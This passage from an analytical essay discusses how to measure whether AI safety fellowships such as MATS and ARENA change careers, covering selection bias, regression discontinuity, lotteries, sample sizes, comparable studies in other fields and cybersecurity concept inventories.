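| 7.0 | 27 | 70% | 10.3 |
| 7.1 | 46 | 80% | 18.9 |
| 8.0 | 21 | 48% | 0.9 |
| 8.1 | 75 | 63% | 8.3 |
| 9.0 | 87 | 14% | 2.2 |

Cohort 9.0 had only about six months to publish, while cohort 6.0 had about two years. Its low publication rate of 14 percent is therefore very weak evidence about the quality of its fellows, who received the highest average mentor ratings of the four cohorts with published scores. A fairer comparison would count each cohort's publications at the same point, such as 18 months after the program.

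People who stayed for an extension published more often in every round. They had more paid months to finish a paper, but mentors' endorsements also helped decide who could stay, so the people who stayed probably included many who were already doing best. The table can't separate the two explanations.

Applications also predict who will publish. The equations that MATS fitted to application data had AUCs of 0.72 to 0.78, but these are too optimistic because MATS again tested each equation on the same fellows used to fit it. For the two most recent cohorts in that analysis, the best single predictor was reviewers' score for the applicant's earlier publications. People who had published before tended to publish again, as one would expect even if the program had taught them nothing.

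A program could learn more from the papers it already has by asking every author, including the mentor, who chose the question, designed the experiments, wrote the code and interpreted the results. It could then check whether fellows took on more of these tasks in their second paper than in their first. This would still measure skill only indirectly, through responsibility, but mentors are unlikely to keep giving the experimental design to someone who does it badly.

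### Vouching for people

A fellowship that taught its participants nothing could still be useful to employers if it selected good people. In the comments on the audit, one reader argued that a selective program saves employers the work of finding and assessing candidates. Thomas-Walters agreed that this is a real service, even if every alum would have entered the field anyway.

Suppose one in ten applicants could do a job, and an accurate work test costs the employer $1,000 in staff time per person. The employer has to test ten people on average to find one it can hire, which costs $10,000. If four in ten alumni of a fellowship could do the job, testing only alumni takes 2.5 tests on average and costs $2,500. The employer saves $7,500 per hire, whether the fellowship taught the alumni their skills or selected people who already had them.

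In Holton and Yagudin's model, this improves allocation. The field has the same researchers with the same skills, but more of them end up in jobs that suit them, and they start sooner. Senior staff, who are scarce, also spend less time on hiring.

A fellowship is an expensive way to screen people, though. MATS spends $5,000 a month on each fellow's living costs, or about $15,000 over 12 weeks, before it pays for housing, computing or staff. If employers needed only the admission decision, MATS could send them the list of fellows on the first day. The better argument for screening people through a whole fellowship is that mentors observe them for months, and Anthropic can use what its mentors learn when it hires its own fellows.

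Vouching can also do harm. An employer that reads only applications from alumni saves money but misses equally good people who never applied to a fellowship or narrowly failed to get in. The employer in the example would still find someone who can do the job, so it might never notice that it had missed them.

Thomas-Walters suggests asking hiring managers what they would have spent to find the same person. At the time of hiring, a program could also ask who the other finalists were and what the employer would have done if the alum had not applied. The answers are still estimates, but employers can base them on a list of real candidates, while alumni have to imagine a different career.

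Kairos is trying to organize this kind of vouching across programs. It is building Talent Commons, a database where programs share information about participants and job applicants who consent, and is piloting it with several organizations in the United States. Employers would use it to look for candidates. Kairos also hopes to use it to track what programs achieve, which would help when alumni ignore surveys. People will be able to see everything on their own profiles, which is fair to them, but mentors who know this may leave out the criticism an employer would most want to read.

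## Comparisons with people who did not attend

A placement rate can't show what a program changed, because it leaves out people who never attended. In her audit of 17 programs, Thomas-Walters looked for published comparisons with non-attendees, such as rejected applicants, and found none. Programs that discussed their counterfactual effect had asked participants to estimate it.

| What the program had published | Programs (of 17) |
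|---|---|
| A comparison group of any kind | 0 |
| Outcome measures chosen before a cohort began | 0 |
| The full cost per outcome | 1 |
| The response rate of its alumni survey | 2 |
| Caveats next to its main figure | 2 |

Thomas-Walters is an evaluation specialist who was new to AI safety and had no stake in any of the programs. She used AI to search for the figures, then checked each one herself. By her count, funders have put at least $70 million into such programs.

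The audit covers only what programs made public. Kidd replied that Coefficient Giving, a large funder of the field, had investigated MATS in detail several times without releasing the results. Funders may know more than the public, but outsiders can't tell whether those investigations compared fellows with people who did not attend. ML4Good said it would try to include a comparison group for its next cohort.

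### Program effect and selection bias

Let A be the share of participants who later work in AI safety, and C the share of a comparison group who do. Let B be the share of participants who would have worked in the field without the program. Then

A − C = (A − B) + (B − C)

The left side is the gap an evaluator observes. A − B is the program's effect on its participants, and B − C is selection bias, the gap that would exist between the two groups even if nobody had attended.

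Suppose 80 of 100 fellows work in AI safety two years later, compared with 35 of 100 rejected applicants. The gap is 45 points. If 65 of the fellows would have found such work without the program, the program added 15 points and selection accounts for the other 30. If all 80 would have, the program added none. An evaluator sees the same numbers in both cases, because nobody can observe how many fellows would have found such work without the program.

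Thomas-Walters suspects that B is high at MATS, where 30 percent of surveyed alumni said they would have taken part without a stipend. She argues that people this motivated would probably have entered the field anyway. The alumni's answer is good evidence of motivation, but highly motivated people can still fail to find a mentor or a job in alignment research.

Selection bias can also make a program look worse than it is. Kidd points out that the best applicants would presumably take a full-time job at a safety organization over a place at MATS if offered both. If an evaluator counted those people as non-participants, C could be higher than B.

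### Near misses, cutoffs and lotteries

The simplest comparison is with near misses, the applicants who scored just below the admission cutoff. A program takes the scores from an old admission round, picks a band on each side of the cutoff, looks up what everyone in the two bands is doing after a fixed time, and calculates the difference in outcome rates. Thomas-Walters recommends starting here because programs already have the scores and can find most applicants' careers online. Senior researchers' ratings of newcomers are noisy, so an applicant just below the cutoff is probably about as good as one just above it.

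Some bias remains because the accepted group still has higher scores on average. Suppose scores run from 0 to 100 and the cutoff is 70. Without the program, an applicant's percent chance of getting a safety job is their score minus 10, and attending adds 10 percentage points. Rejected applicants with scores between 60 and 70 average 65, so 55 percent of them get a safety job. Accepted applicants with scores between 70 and 80 average 75, so 75 percent of them get one. The gap is 20 percentage points, twice the program's real effect. Narrowing each band to two points reduces the gap to 12 percentage points but excludes about four fifths of the people from the study.

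Regression discontinuity removes the rest of this bias. The evaluator plots each applicant's outcome against their score, fits one line to the rejected applicants and another to the accepted ones, and extends both lines to the cutoff. In the example, the cutoff is a score of 70, where the line for rejected applicants reaches 60 percent and the line for accepted applicants reaches 70 percent. The gap of 10 percentage points is the true effect.

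The method fails if staff moved applicants they liked over the cutoff, or if a straight line fits the data badly. Evaluators can check for some of these problems by repeating the analysis on something the program couldn't have changed, such as papers published before the application. A jump at the cutoff in this repeated analysis means the two groups already differed.

Admission scores rarely determine exactly who attends. Some people above the cutoff decline, and some below it get in another way. In this case, called a "fuzzy" regression discontinuity, the evaluator divides the jump in outcomes at the cutoff by the jump in attendance. If safety employment jumps by 8 percentage points and attendance by 80, the estimated effect of attending is 10 percentage points.

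Comparing applicants just above and below a score cutoff would be especially hard at MATS, because its composite score only decides who reaches the last stage, where mentors want about one in five of the lowest scorers. Crossing the cutoff therefore raises the chance of a place by 20 percentage points at most. Any effect of the fellowship on careers would look a fifth as large, and a study would need 25 times as many people to detect it. Mentors' rankings would work better. If each stream ranked a few more people than it could take, MATS could compare the last person who got a place with the next one on the list.

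A lottery avoids the need for scores. Staff first accept the applicants they are sure about and reject those who clearly fall short. They then draw lots for the remaining places among the applicants in between, and follow both winners and losers. Chance alone decides who is in each group, so B and C are equal on average and the expected selection bias is zero. The evaluator has to count everyone in the group the draw put them in, even a winner who quits or a loser who attends another fellowship, because reassigning people afterward would reintroduce selection bias. Security researchers have already run randomized trials of phishing training.

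One commenter on the audit, who generally favored randomized studies, called a lottery "ethically a bit savage and unfair" for a flagship program at a critical point in someone's career. Another replied that if a program has n places, its ranking of the best 2n applicants is probably mostly noise, so a lottery announced in advance is no less fair than its usual decision. The second commenter also suggested giving applicants who lose the draw a certificate saying they had made the final selection. This would improve the study too, because those applicants would have much of the credential without the training, and any remaining gap between them and the fellows would depend more on what the fellows learned and whom they met.

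### How many people a study needs

Suppose half of the people who lose a lottery end up working in AI safety. To detect a higher rate among the winners, a study needs this many people in each group:

n = {1.96√[2p̄(1 − p̄)] + 0.84√[p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)]}² / (p₂ − p₁)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two rates and p̄ is their average. The 1.96 sets the false positive rate at 5 percent, and the 0.84 sets the chance of detecting a real effect at 80 percent. Detecting a rise from 50 to 70 percent requires (1.358 + 0.570)²/0.04, or 93 people per group. Detecting a rise from 50 to 60 percent requires nearly 390 per group, because halving the effect roughly quadruples the required sample.

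Regression discontinuity needs more people because it compares two fitted lines at the cutoff, where each line ends and its estimate is less certain than in the middle. If scores are evenly spread within each band, the variance at the end of a line is four times that of a simple average. The study then needs about 370 people on each side of the cutoff to detect the larger effect and about 1,550 to detect the smaller one. If attendance jumps by only 80 percentage points at the cutoff, detecting the larger effect takes about 580 people on each side.

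Alignment programs are much smaller than this. The next table assumes that each program fills a third of its places by lottery and that at least as many applicants lose the lottery as win it.

| Program | Places per round | Places in the lottery | Rounds to detect 50 to 70% | Rounds to detect 50 to 60% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATS | 120 | 40 | 3 | 10 |
| Anthropic | 32 | 11 | 9 | 36 |
| ARENA | 30 | 10 | 10 | 39 |
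| Pivotal | 25 | 8 | 12 | 49 |
| LASR Labs | 16 | 5 | 19 | 78 |
| All five together | 223 | 74 | 2 | 6 |

MATS could detect the larger effect with a year of cohorts, while ARENA would need more rounds than it has held so far. Programs can reduce the number of winners they need by following more losers, who are plentiful. With three losers for every winner, a study needs 62 winners instead of 93.

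A small study could do harm if people misread it. Suppose MATS ran one lottery with 40 winners and 40 losers and found 60 percent of the winners and 50 percent of the losers in safety jobs. The 95 percent confidence interval for the difference would run from about −12 to +32 points. One commenter on the audit worried that people would take such a result as proof that the program doesn't work. Another replied that this conclusion would require a test designed to rule out any effect large enough to matter, and that funders can make reasonable decisions with less certainty than the usual statistical threshold requires.

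Pooling across programs mostly solves the problem of small samples, but it averages the effects of very different programs. If ARENA's effect were 20 points and another program's were zero, a pooled study might estimate 10 for both. Programs would also need to agree on what counts as a safety job. A shared dataset would let the evaluator see when people who lost one program's lottery attended another's fellowship. Thomas-Walters notes that Kairos's Talent Commons would provide most of what such a study needs.

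### Consent, preregistration and blind coding

Applicants gave programs their details only to apply for a place, so Thomas-Walters says a program should either ask past applicants for new consent or document why its interest in the research justifies using their data. Analysts should work with codes instead of names and report no individual's results. For future rounds, she recommends adding a consent checkbox to the application form. Programs should ask before the decision because rejected applicants may be less willing to help afterward, and those who agree may be the ones whose careers went well.

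Retrospective studies also give programs many chances to make themselves look good. A commenter with a background in global health pointed out that MATS could run the analysis privately and share its data only if it liked the result. Another suggested preregistration, in which the evaluators publish dated outcome definitions and an analysis plan before anyone sees the data. Preregistration can't prove that nobody has already looked at old records, so an outside analyst should also get the complete list of applicants.

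How a study defines its outcome can change the result. Thomas-Walters proposes full-time work on AI safety 18 months after the admission decision as the main outcome, with publications as a secondary one. But a MATS fellow who stays for a 12-month extension may have finished only a month or two before the 18-month mark. If the extension counts as full-time safety work, MATS can raise its measured effect by funding more extensions. A second measurement at three years would show how many of these fellows found jobs elsewhere.

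Whoever decides whether a job counts as safety work shouldn't know who attended the program. Many alumni list the fellowship in the same profile as the job, so someone else would first have to copy out each person's current title and employer. The search for this information also has to be equally thorough for both groups. Programs keep in touch with their alumni and publish pages about them, so a rejected applicant with an equally good job is easier to miss.

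### Urgency, mentors and slow results

Kidd objected to parts of this agenda. As in his response to the AI Safety Camp assessment, he stressed that MATS mainly aims to get people into the field sooner, which is why it picks the strongest applicants. In the MATS alumni survey, 10 percent said the program had sped up a publication by more than six months, and 14 percent said by one to six months.

Thomas-Walters replied that this goal makes a comparison easier, since evaluators can observe how long admitted and rejected applicants take to find a first job. They would need to check employment at several dates. If 60 percent of fellows and 40 percent of narrowly rejected applicants work in the field after one year, but 75 percent of both groups do after three, the program brought people in sooner without increasing the number who joined. An evaluator who checked only after one year would wrongly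 conclude that the program added 20 researchers per hundred fellows.

Kidd also objected to randomizing admissions. He expects artificial general intelligence within a few years, so he thinks every cohort matters and that even slightly weaker fellows could waste the best mentors' time. Those mentors volunteer, and strong ones seem much rarer than strong fellows. They choose whom to supervise, and MATS can't make them accept someone a lottery picked. The outcomes he cares about most, such as new research organizations and leading roles at existing ones, typically take another 6 to 18 months to appear.

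Thomas-Walters answered that urgency is a reason to prefer the retrospective design, which doesn't randomize anyone, assign mentors fellows they don't want or make any cohort worse. It also largely avoids the problem of slow outcomes, because most of MATS's past cohorts finished long enough ago to measure their outcomes. The problem is more serious for a lottery, because with three cohorts a year, four or five more would start during an 18-month wait. If Kidd is right about how little time remains, the results would come too late to guide many others.

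The objection about mentors is also weaker than it looks. A mentor with one place left could name two or three applicants they would be equally happy to supervise, and MATS could pick one at random. If mentors say they always have a preference, MATS could ask them to explain their choices and later check whether the preferred applicants did better. So far, application data have only weakly predicted mentors' own ratings of fellows.

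Kidd also doubted that MATS would learn much from a randomized trial beyond how fellowships compare with other uses of money. The commenter from global health thought a trial would show how the program helps. For instance, it might show that fellows get more jobs than applicants who lost the lottery, but not better ones. Kidd suggested quicker measures, including having a panel of experts assess fellows' research at the end of the program.

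A panel or a skills test would be especially useful with a comparison group. If the winners and losers of a lottery took the same engineering test after three months, MATS could estimate its effect on skill before anyone's career had time to develop. This would also require fewer people than comparing careers. If scores had a standard deviation of 20 points, detecting a 10-point difference would take 63 people per group, or about 32 if everyone also took a test beforehand that correlated at 0.7 with the later one. The program would have to pay the losers for their time, and the comparison would no longer be fair if many of them skipped the test.

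The commenters also disagreed about who should do the evaluating. Kidd first wrote that an independent analysis isn't necessarily better than a funder's internal one. He later clarified that he would prefer a capable independent team, but thought it would need expertise in AI safety strategy that is hard to hire. He argued that nobody can directly observe a reduction in the risk of human extinction, and that short-term substitutes may mislead. That is a good argument when the question is whether alumni's work matters, but counting how many alumni and near misses have safety jobs, or grading their code, takes much less strategic knowledge.

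Programs need some measure of what participants gain, because a program that does nothing still uses mentors' time and months of participants' time, and because a manager can't otherwise know whether a change was an improvement. One commenter rejected impact analysis altogether, arguing that the programs obviously work, or at least hurt nobody, and that a good manager with a short-term performance target would improve them more than an impact analyst would.

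### The strongest participants

Near-miss studies and regression discontinuity estimate a program's effect on people who barely got in. A commenter who had rated hundreds of applicants, including for ML4Good, thought these methods left out the participants who matter most. The commenter expected the top three participants in a camp of 15 to have more impact than the other 12 combined. Comparing the fifteenth-ranked applicant with the sixteenth doesn't measure the program's effect on those three. The commenter also couldn't recall anyone from the bottom tenth of those admitted who turned out to be in the top tenth.

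Thomas-Walters replied that the strongest applicants are the most likely to reach the field without help. They may achieve a lot, but the program deserves credit only for the difference it made. She agreed that a cutoff study can't measure the average effect on a whole cohort. It is more useful to a funder deciding whether a program should take 70 people instead of 60 than to one deciding whether the program should exist.

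Her argument works better for jobs than for achievements. An outstanding engineer may be certain to find a safety job and still achieve far more with the right mentor or co-founder. Kidd quotes Marius Hobbhahn, who leads the safety organization Apollo Research, as saying that it would not exist without MATS. If that is true, this case may be worth more than dozens of ordinary placements, and no study of near misses would have found it. A lottery wouldn't help much either, since no program would leave admitting its best applicants to chance. For these people, evaluators have to rely on detailed case histories, ideally checked with co-founders, funders and former colleagues who have less reason to credit the fellowship.

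### Displacement

Even a perfect estimate of a program's effect on its participants wouldn't show its effect on the field. Thomas-Walters argues that a placement adds a researcher only if the participant would not otherwise have got such a job and the employer would not otherwise have hired someone equally good. Suppose a program gets 20 extra people per hundred participants into safety jobs, and for 15 of them the employer would have hired someone just as capable. The field then gains at most five researchers in those jobs, plus any contribution the 15 displaced candidates make elsewhere.

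Displacement can also distort the comparison, because near misses and fellows apply for many of the same jobs. Suppose Ines and Tom are equally good, the fellowship admits Ines and rejects Tom, and a testing team has one vacancy. Tom would have got the job if the fellowship didn't exist, but now Ines gets it. An evaluator comparing the two sees one success and one failure and concludes that the fellowship works, even though the team gains one researcher either way. Comparing applicants who were admitted and rejected by lottery has the same flaw.

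How often a junior placement displaces another candidate depends on whether employers are short of good junior candidates. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* suggests that the scarcest people are senior mentors, experienced managers and grantmakers. If so, many junior placements probably displace someone. But fellows who start organizations create jobs, and a commenter on the audit pointed out that many positions in the field don't exist yet when a fellowship begins.

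Thomas-Walters thinks evaluators could test this with hiring data, such as how long vacancies stay open, how often employers readvertise them, and why searches fail. The only organization she found that came close to publishing such evidence was 80,000 Hours, which reported 15 cases in which its headhunting led an employer to hire someone the employer wasn't otherwise considering. Those cases don't show how good the employer's next choice was.

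### Boot camps for doctoral students

Evaluators in other fields have made many of these comparisons, and the closest parallel to ARENA is discouraging. *Null effects of boot camps and short-format training for PhD students* (Feldon, Jeong and colleagues, 2017) followed 294 new doctoral students in the life sciences at 53 American universities. Forty-eight of them had attended either a boot camp of two days to two weeks or a "bridge" program of four to eight weeks, just before or after their first year.

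The students submitted research proposals or reports they had written alone, one from before the doctoral program and one at the end of each of its first two years. Two experts scored each document on much the same skills as in the earlier studies of doctoral proposals, but without knowing who wrote it. The researchers also surveyed the students and verified their publications.

Feldon and colleagues found no reliable difference between students who had attended and those who hadn't across 115 comparisons. Two or four comparisons, depending on which background factors they controlled for, were statistically significant at the usual threshold, and all of these favored the students who had not attended. That is fewer than the six or so significant results that chance alone would produce.

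Earlier evaluations had reported that students and faculty loved such programs. The researchers suggest that students mistake intensity for effectiveness. They cite an experiment in which students learned statistics better when the material was spread over six months than when it was taught in eight weeks. They also cite other research in which learners tended to prefer the more concentrated format.

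Karen Word raises several objections in *When Do Workshops Work?* (2017), written for the Carpentries, a nonprofit that teaches two-day coding workshops. Word points out that the 48 students had attended programs with different aims. If ten learned to write grant proposals and 13 learned statistics, an analysis of all 48 could miss both gains. The doctoral programs also went on to teach everyone much of the same material, so any head start may have disappeared before the first follow-up, at the end of the first year.

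These objections are reasonable, and the sample was small. With groups of 48 and 246, a single comparison has an 80 percent chance of detecting a difference of about 0.44 standard deviations and a lower chance of detecting a smaller one. Correcting for 115 comparisons reduces those chances further. So the study makes large, lasting gains unlikely but can't rule out modest ones. It also didn't directly test programming, which 23 of the students had been taught and which is most of what ARENA teaches.

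Word's own evidence is weaker because it comes from a survey with no comparison group, done at a time when researchers were taking up programming anyway. Of the 530 people surveyed, all of whom had attended Carpentries workshops, 77 percent said they were more confident with the tools, and the share using them daily was 14.5 percentage points higher than before.

In alignment, a head start could still matter even if it later disappears. If a bootcamp makes someone a competent engineer nine months sooner than a job would have, Feldon's method would show no effect after two years, but Kidd would consider those nine months the point of the program.

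### Start-ups and physicians

Longer programs with individual guidance have done better. *The Effects of Business Accelerators on Venture Performance* (Gonzalez-Uribe and Leatherbee, 2017) studied 3,258 applicants to Start-Up Chile, a government program for new companies. Each cohort had about 100 companies, and each company got about $40,000 and six months of shared office space. About 20 companies per cohort also won places in an entrepreneurship school through a pitching contest. The school consisted mainly of monthly half-hour meetings with staff, peers and industry experts, along with introductions and publicity.

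Both selections used scores, so the researchers could apply regression discontinuity to each. Money and office space alone had no detectable effect. For companies near the contest's cutoff, adding the school raised the chance of getting more funding by 21 percent, and average employment went from 0.9 people to 1.8 within about five years.

This suggests that guidance can matter more than money, which is encouraging for fellowships built around mentors. But only 59 companies attended the school, and Gonzalez-Uribe and Leatherbee acknowledge that the credential of winning a public contest may explain part of the gain. Leatherbee also sat on Start-Up Chile's advisory board during the research.

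Azoulay and colleagues studied a program that more closely resembles a research fellowship, the Associate Training Program of the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), which brought young physicians to the NIH to do research during the Vietnam War. Among 3,075 people who applied between 1965 and 1975, they compared attendees with applicants who passed the first screening but didn't get a place. Attendees were about twice as likely to take a research-focused job afterward, and they later published more and won more grants. The researchers adjusted for differences in the applicants' records, but interviewers may have chosen people for qualities that those records don't show. The program also lasted years, so its effects may differ from those of programs that last weeks.

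### Grants just above and below the line

A person's career can improve without any visible improvement in their work. *The Matthew effect in science funding* (Bol, de Vaan and van de Rijt, 2018) studied a Dutch grant of €250,000 for recent PhDs. It used the grant's strict cutoff to compare the two lowest-ranked winners in each competition with the two highest-ranked losers.

| Later outcome | Just missed the grant | Just won it |
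|---|---|---|
| Applied for a mid-career grant | 40% | 59% |
| Won a mid-career grant | 10% | 26% |
| Full professor in 2018 | 19% | 28% |

Eight years later, applicants who had narrowly won the first grant had received about €180,000 more in further funding than those who had narrowly missed it. But Bol and colleagues found no jump at the cutoff in publications, citations or a combined index of the two. The first grant may have led to further funding by impressing later reviewers or giving winners time to write better proposals.

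Winners were also more likely to apply for the mid-career grant, and 59 percent of them did. A quarter of the narrow losers who applied won it. If the winners who applied had succeeded at that same rate, about 15 percent of all winners would have received the grant. More frequent applications therefore explain roughly 5 points of the 16-point gap.

If a near-miss study of an alignment program found that fellows got more safety jobs than narrowly rejected applicants, that wouldn't show that the fellows had become more skilled, and it might not even show that the program had helped them. The Dutch gap could exist because winning encouraged people or because losing discouraged them, and a program can't count discouraging the people it rejects as a benefit. If rejection by MATS leads some good applicants to give up on the field, the comparison will make MATS look more effective. Bol and colleagues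 suggest telling narrow losers how close they came, which any fellowship could do at no cost.

A later replication, *The Matthew effect and early-career setbacks in research funding*, found a much smaller effect across 109,624 applications to 14 funding programs in Europe and North America. Among all applicants, 26 percent of those who won early funding also won later funding, compared with 15 percent of those who didn't. Among applicants near the cutoff, the figures were 20 and 18 percent, a difference that could be due to chance. Most of the 11-point gap was therefore selection bias, and comparing fellows with all rejected applicants could likewise overstate a fellowship's effect.

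The replication also re-examined an earlier finding that narrow losers who apply again go on to do more highly cited work than narrow winners. The difference appeared again among people who had reapplied, but disappeared when the researchers counted all narrow winners and losers. This is probably because losers tended to reapply only if their work was going well. Comparing MATS alumni only with rejected applicants still working in AI safety would be the same mistake, because it would leave out the applicants who gave up.

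### A conference and its mailing list

The nearest thing to a comparison study from the communities around AI safety is about a conference. *Case-control survey of EAGx attendees finds no behavioural or attitudinal changes* (Fodor and Tidmarsh, 2024) compared people who attended a 2023 effective altruism conference in Australia with people from the movement's mailing list and online groups who hadn't. Fodor and Tidmarsh had helped organize the conference. Both groups answered the same questions twice, about six months apart, and 78 people completed the study.

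The two groups differed from the start. Attendees had gone to an average of 5.7 events in the previous six months, compared with 3.1 for the others, and knew an average of 12.9 people in the movement well enough to ask a favor, compared with 4.9. The researchers therefore compared how much each group changed rather than where each ended up, a method called difference in differences. This method corrects for any gap that stays constant, but not for one that would have grown or shrunk even if nobody had attended.

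Of 20 measures, only donations changed differently in the two groups. Attendees gave A$43 more than before and the others gave A$1,263 less, a difference of A$1,306. Fodor and Tidmarsh don't believe the conference caused this. Some people donate once a year, before the Australian tax year ends in June, and the second survey asked only about the months since then. Without the donors who seemed to fit that pattern, the difference fell to A$341 and was no longer significant.

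For most measures, the researchers could rule out effects larger than about 20 percent. But only about 15 percent of attendees completed both surveys, so if the conference changed the careers of one attendee in ten, the study would have included only a few of them. About 42 percent of each group dropped out between the surveys, despite reminders, a sticker and a $50 donation to a charity of their choice. The study cost about 4,000 Australian dollars and took about 100 hours of work.

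## How security education tests knowledge and adversarial thinking

Alignment programs have few direct tests of skill to use in such comparisons. Computer security education has more, and it also trains people to foresee how a system will fail when an intelligent opponent is looking for weaknesses. In alignment, that opponent may be a person misusing a model or the model itself.

Skill is easier to test in security than in alignment. Security students can practice on attacks that have already happened, while many of the failures that worry alignment researchers involve systems nobody has built yet. A student who attacks a practice server knows within minutes whether the attack worked, but a method for supervising future models may go untested for years. Security experts also agree on more of the right answers than alignment researchers do, though they often have to choose between a good defense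 and a better one.

Most security teachers make little use of these advantages. *A Systematic Mapping Study on Teaching of Security Concepts in Programming Courses* (2024) found that most studies relied on a survey after the course, which can't measure skill. *An Evidence-Based Curriculum Initiative for Hardware Reverse Engineering Education* (2024) compared the published evaluations of eight courses. One evaluation contained only anecdotes, and the most thorough paired each survey with a quiz.

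### Building a test from misconceptions

A concept inventory is a multiple-choice test of the central ideas in a subject, with wrong answers that match common misunderstandings. The best known, the Force Concept Inventory, helped change how physics is taught because it let teachers compare their methods. Sherman, Herman and colleagues built two for security and describe the process in *Experiences and Lessons Learned Creating and Validating Concept Inventories for Cybersecurity* (2020). The Cybersecurity Concept Inventory is for students who have finished a first course, and the Cybersecurity Curriculum Assessment is for those who have finished a whole degree or track. Each has 25 questions, with five answer choices per question.

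The team started by asking 36 experts which concepts mattered most. It used the Delphi method, in which experts rate ideas separately, read one another's anonymous ratings and comments, and then rate again, which keeps forceful people from dominating. Many of the experts pushed for favorite topics such as policy or forensics, but after three rounds they settled on five concepts that together come close to threat modeling: identifying vulnerabilities, identifying attacks, devising a defense, identifying security goals, and identifying likely targets and attackers.

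Next, the team held 26 one-hour interviews in which students reasoned aloud about invented situations. In one, Bob gets an email from his manager Alice, who is abroad to present a new product. She writes that the airline has lost her luggage and asks him to send the technical specifications. Some students would have sent them without checking that the request came from Alice. Others would have checked, but then emailed the file unencrypted. Students also tended to believe that encryption stops almost any attack, or that threats come only from outside an organization.

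The team turned mistakes like these into wrong answer choices. An expert should find the best answer easily, while a student with a misconception should be drawn to at least one of the others. Sherman and colleagues now recommend collecting mistakes by asking students the question without choices, which is cheaper. The project's total funding comes to $21,756 per question, although much of that money paid for other research.

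### How well the questions worked

*Initial Validation of the Cybersecurity Concept Inventory* (Offenberger, Herman and colleagues) reports a pilot of the introductory test, which 12 experts had reviewed. *Psychometric Evaluation of the Cybersecurity Concept Inventory* (Poulsen, Herman and colleagues, 2021) reports a later trial of a revised version with more students.

| | Pilot | Revised version |
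|---|---|---|
| Students | 142 | 354 |
| Colleges and universities | 6 | 29 |
| Average score out of 25 | 8.6 | 11.0 |
| Share answering correctly, hardest to easiest question | 10% to 66% | 19% to 68% |
| Discrimination, lowest to highest | 0.13 to 0.47 | 0.24 to 0.50 |
| Reliability | 0.78 | 0.78 |

A question's discrimination is the correlation between answering it correctly and the score on the whole test. Reliability, measured here by Cronbach's alpha, is how consistently the questions measure the same thing, on a scale from 0 to 1. Test developers often want at least 0.7. The average score of 11.0 comes from the share of students who answered each question correctly. Guessing would give an average of 5.

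The statistics showed a flaw in one question that expert review had not fixed. The question described a device that monitors a nuclear treaty between two countries that don't trust each other, and asked about a design for sending its messages. Among the strongest third of students, 59 percent chose the same wrong answer and only 18 percent chose the right one. The right answer was only that the design couldn't meet the requirements, which gave students nothing definite to check. The team rewrote it to say that either country could alter the messages. Poulsen and colleagues report that 32 percent of students answered the revised question correctly, up from 10 percent in the pilot, though the two groups were made up of different students.

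Poulsen and colleagues also estimated how the chance of a correct answer depends on a student's ability:

p = 1/[1 + e^(−a(θ − b))]

Here θ is the student's ability, in standard deviations above or below the average, b is the ability at which half of students answer correctly, and a, the question's discrimination, is how steeply the chance of a correct answer rises with ability. The question with the highest discrimination asks how a law firm can best keep a rival from reading the client records on its local network. The answer is to disconnect the network from the internet, but many students preferred a state-of-the-art firewall. For this question a is 1.47 and b is −0.72, so a student one standard deviation below average has a 40 percent chance of answering correctly, and a student one above has a 93 percent chance. For the least informative question, the same two students have chances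 of 59 and 75 percent.

Even with good questions, a 25-question test measures one person only roughly. For students of about average ability, the standard error is a little under half a standard deviation. That is precise enough to compare two large classes but not two similar students. Employers told Sherman and colleagues they wanted a test for hiring, but the team had not designed or validated either test for that purpose.

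The test also can't show which of the five concepts a student has understood. In the pilot, the reliability of the five questions on each concept ranged from 0.22 to 0.50, with an average of 0.40. Short tests are always less reliable, and the Spearman–Brown formula predicts how much. For a test one fifth as long, it gives

0.2 × 0.78/(1 − 0.8 × 0.78) = 0.41

So the questions on a single concept correlated with each other no more than any five questions from the test would be expected to. Offenberger and colleagues think the concepts are probably too interconnected to separate. Mentors' four scores for MATS fellows overlapped in a similar way, but a halo effect can't explain the overlap on this test, because no rater was involved.

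Other gaps matter more for training programs. Poulsen and colleagues had never given the test before a course, so they don't know whether it can measure gains. They also had no other validated test to compare it with and didn't follow students into jobs. Their results show that the test measures something consistently and that experts consider its content appropriate, but not that high scorers protect systems better.

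For fellowships, the advanced test is probably the better model. *Psychometric Evaluation of the Cybersecurity Curriculum Assessment* (2023) reports that the test was difficult for the 193 students from seven colleges who took it, but gave more information about the strongest students. Most fellows would do well on an easy alignment test before they arrived, leaving little room to measure progress.

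### Adversarial thinking

Recognizing a vulnerability in a list of answers is usually easier than thinking of it unaided. Security teachers call the harder ability adversarial thinking. In *Teaching Adversarial Thinking for Cybersecurity*, Hamman and Hopkinson (2016) found no commonly accepted definition of the term beyond "thinking like a hacker". They propose that it consists of technical capability, an unconventional perspective and strategic reasoning.

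A break-in from the 1980s shows all three. The hacker knew the Unix operating system as well as a professional administrator did. A popular text editor let users send mail by moving files into one another's directories, and the hacker realized that the same feature could move a file into the system's own directory. The developers had probably never considered this, because nobody had a legitimate reason to send mail there. The hacker then altered the logs, and installed back doors in case someone fixed the original flaw.

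Strategic reasoning is the easiest of the three to test, because a game can have a clear winner. The textbook *Invitation to Cybersecurity* describes a game in which one player hides money in one of four boxes and another gets a single guess. If both chose at random, the seeker would win 25 percent of the time. But people avoid the ends of the row and the box whose label stands out, so 45 percent of hiders choose the third box. A seeker who knows this can win 45 percent of the time. Only 11 percent of seekers try the rightmost box, so a hider who uses it will usually keep the money.

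In *Teaching Game Theory to Improve Adversarial Thinking in Cybersecurity Students*, Hamman, Hopkinson and colleagues (2017) tested students before and after two hours of game theory lessons. The students became significantly better at anticipating what other people would do, a skill that many people consider innate. Hamman and colleagues suggest that such lessons could produce better security workers, but the lessons and the test were both about strategic choices. Checking their suggestion would require a different test, such as whether students find more weaknesses in a real network a year later.

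*Adversarial Thinking* (2019) describes a longer module, lasting just over six hours, in which students take a test about a data breach before and after. Analyzing a breach is closer to security work than playing a game, but a student can still learn to analyze one kind of incident without getting better at others.

Employers sometimes look for a broader quality, the "security mindset". *The security mindset*, by Schoenmakers, Greene and colleagues, describes it as a way of thinking that some security professionals have and believe is especially useful in their work. They could be right, but successful people in any field may credit their success to how they think. A useful test of the mindset would have to predict who finds flaws that equally knowledgeable colleagues miss. Alignment programs that say they look for good judgment about risk would need a test that meets the same standard.

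### Capture-the-flag contests

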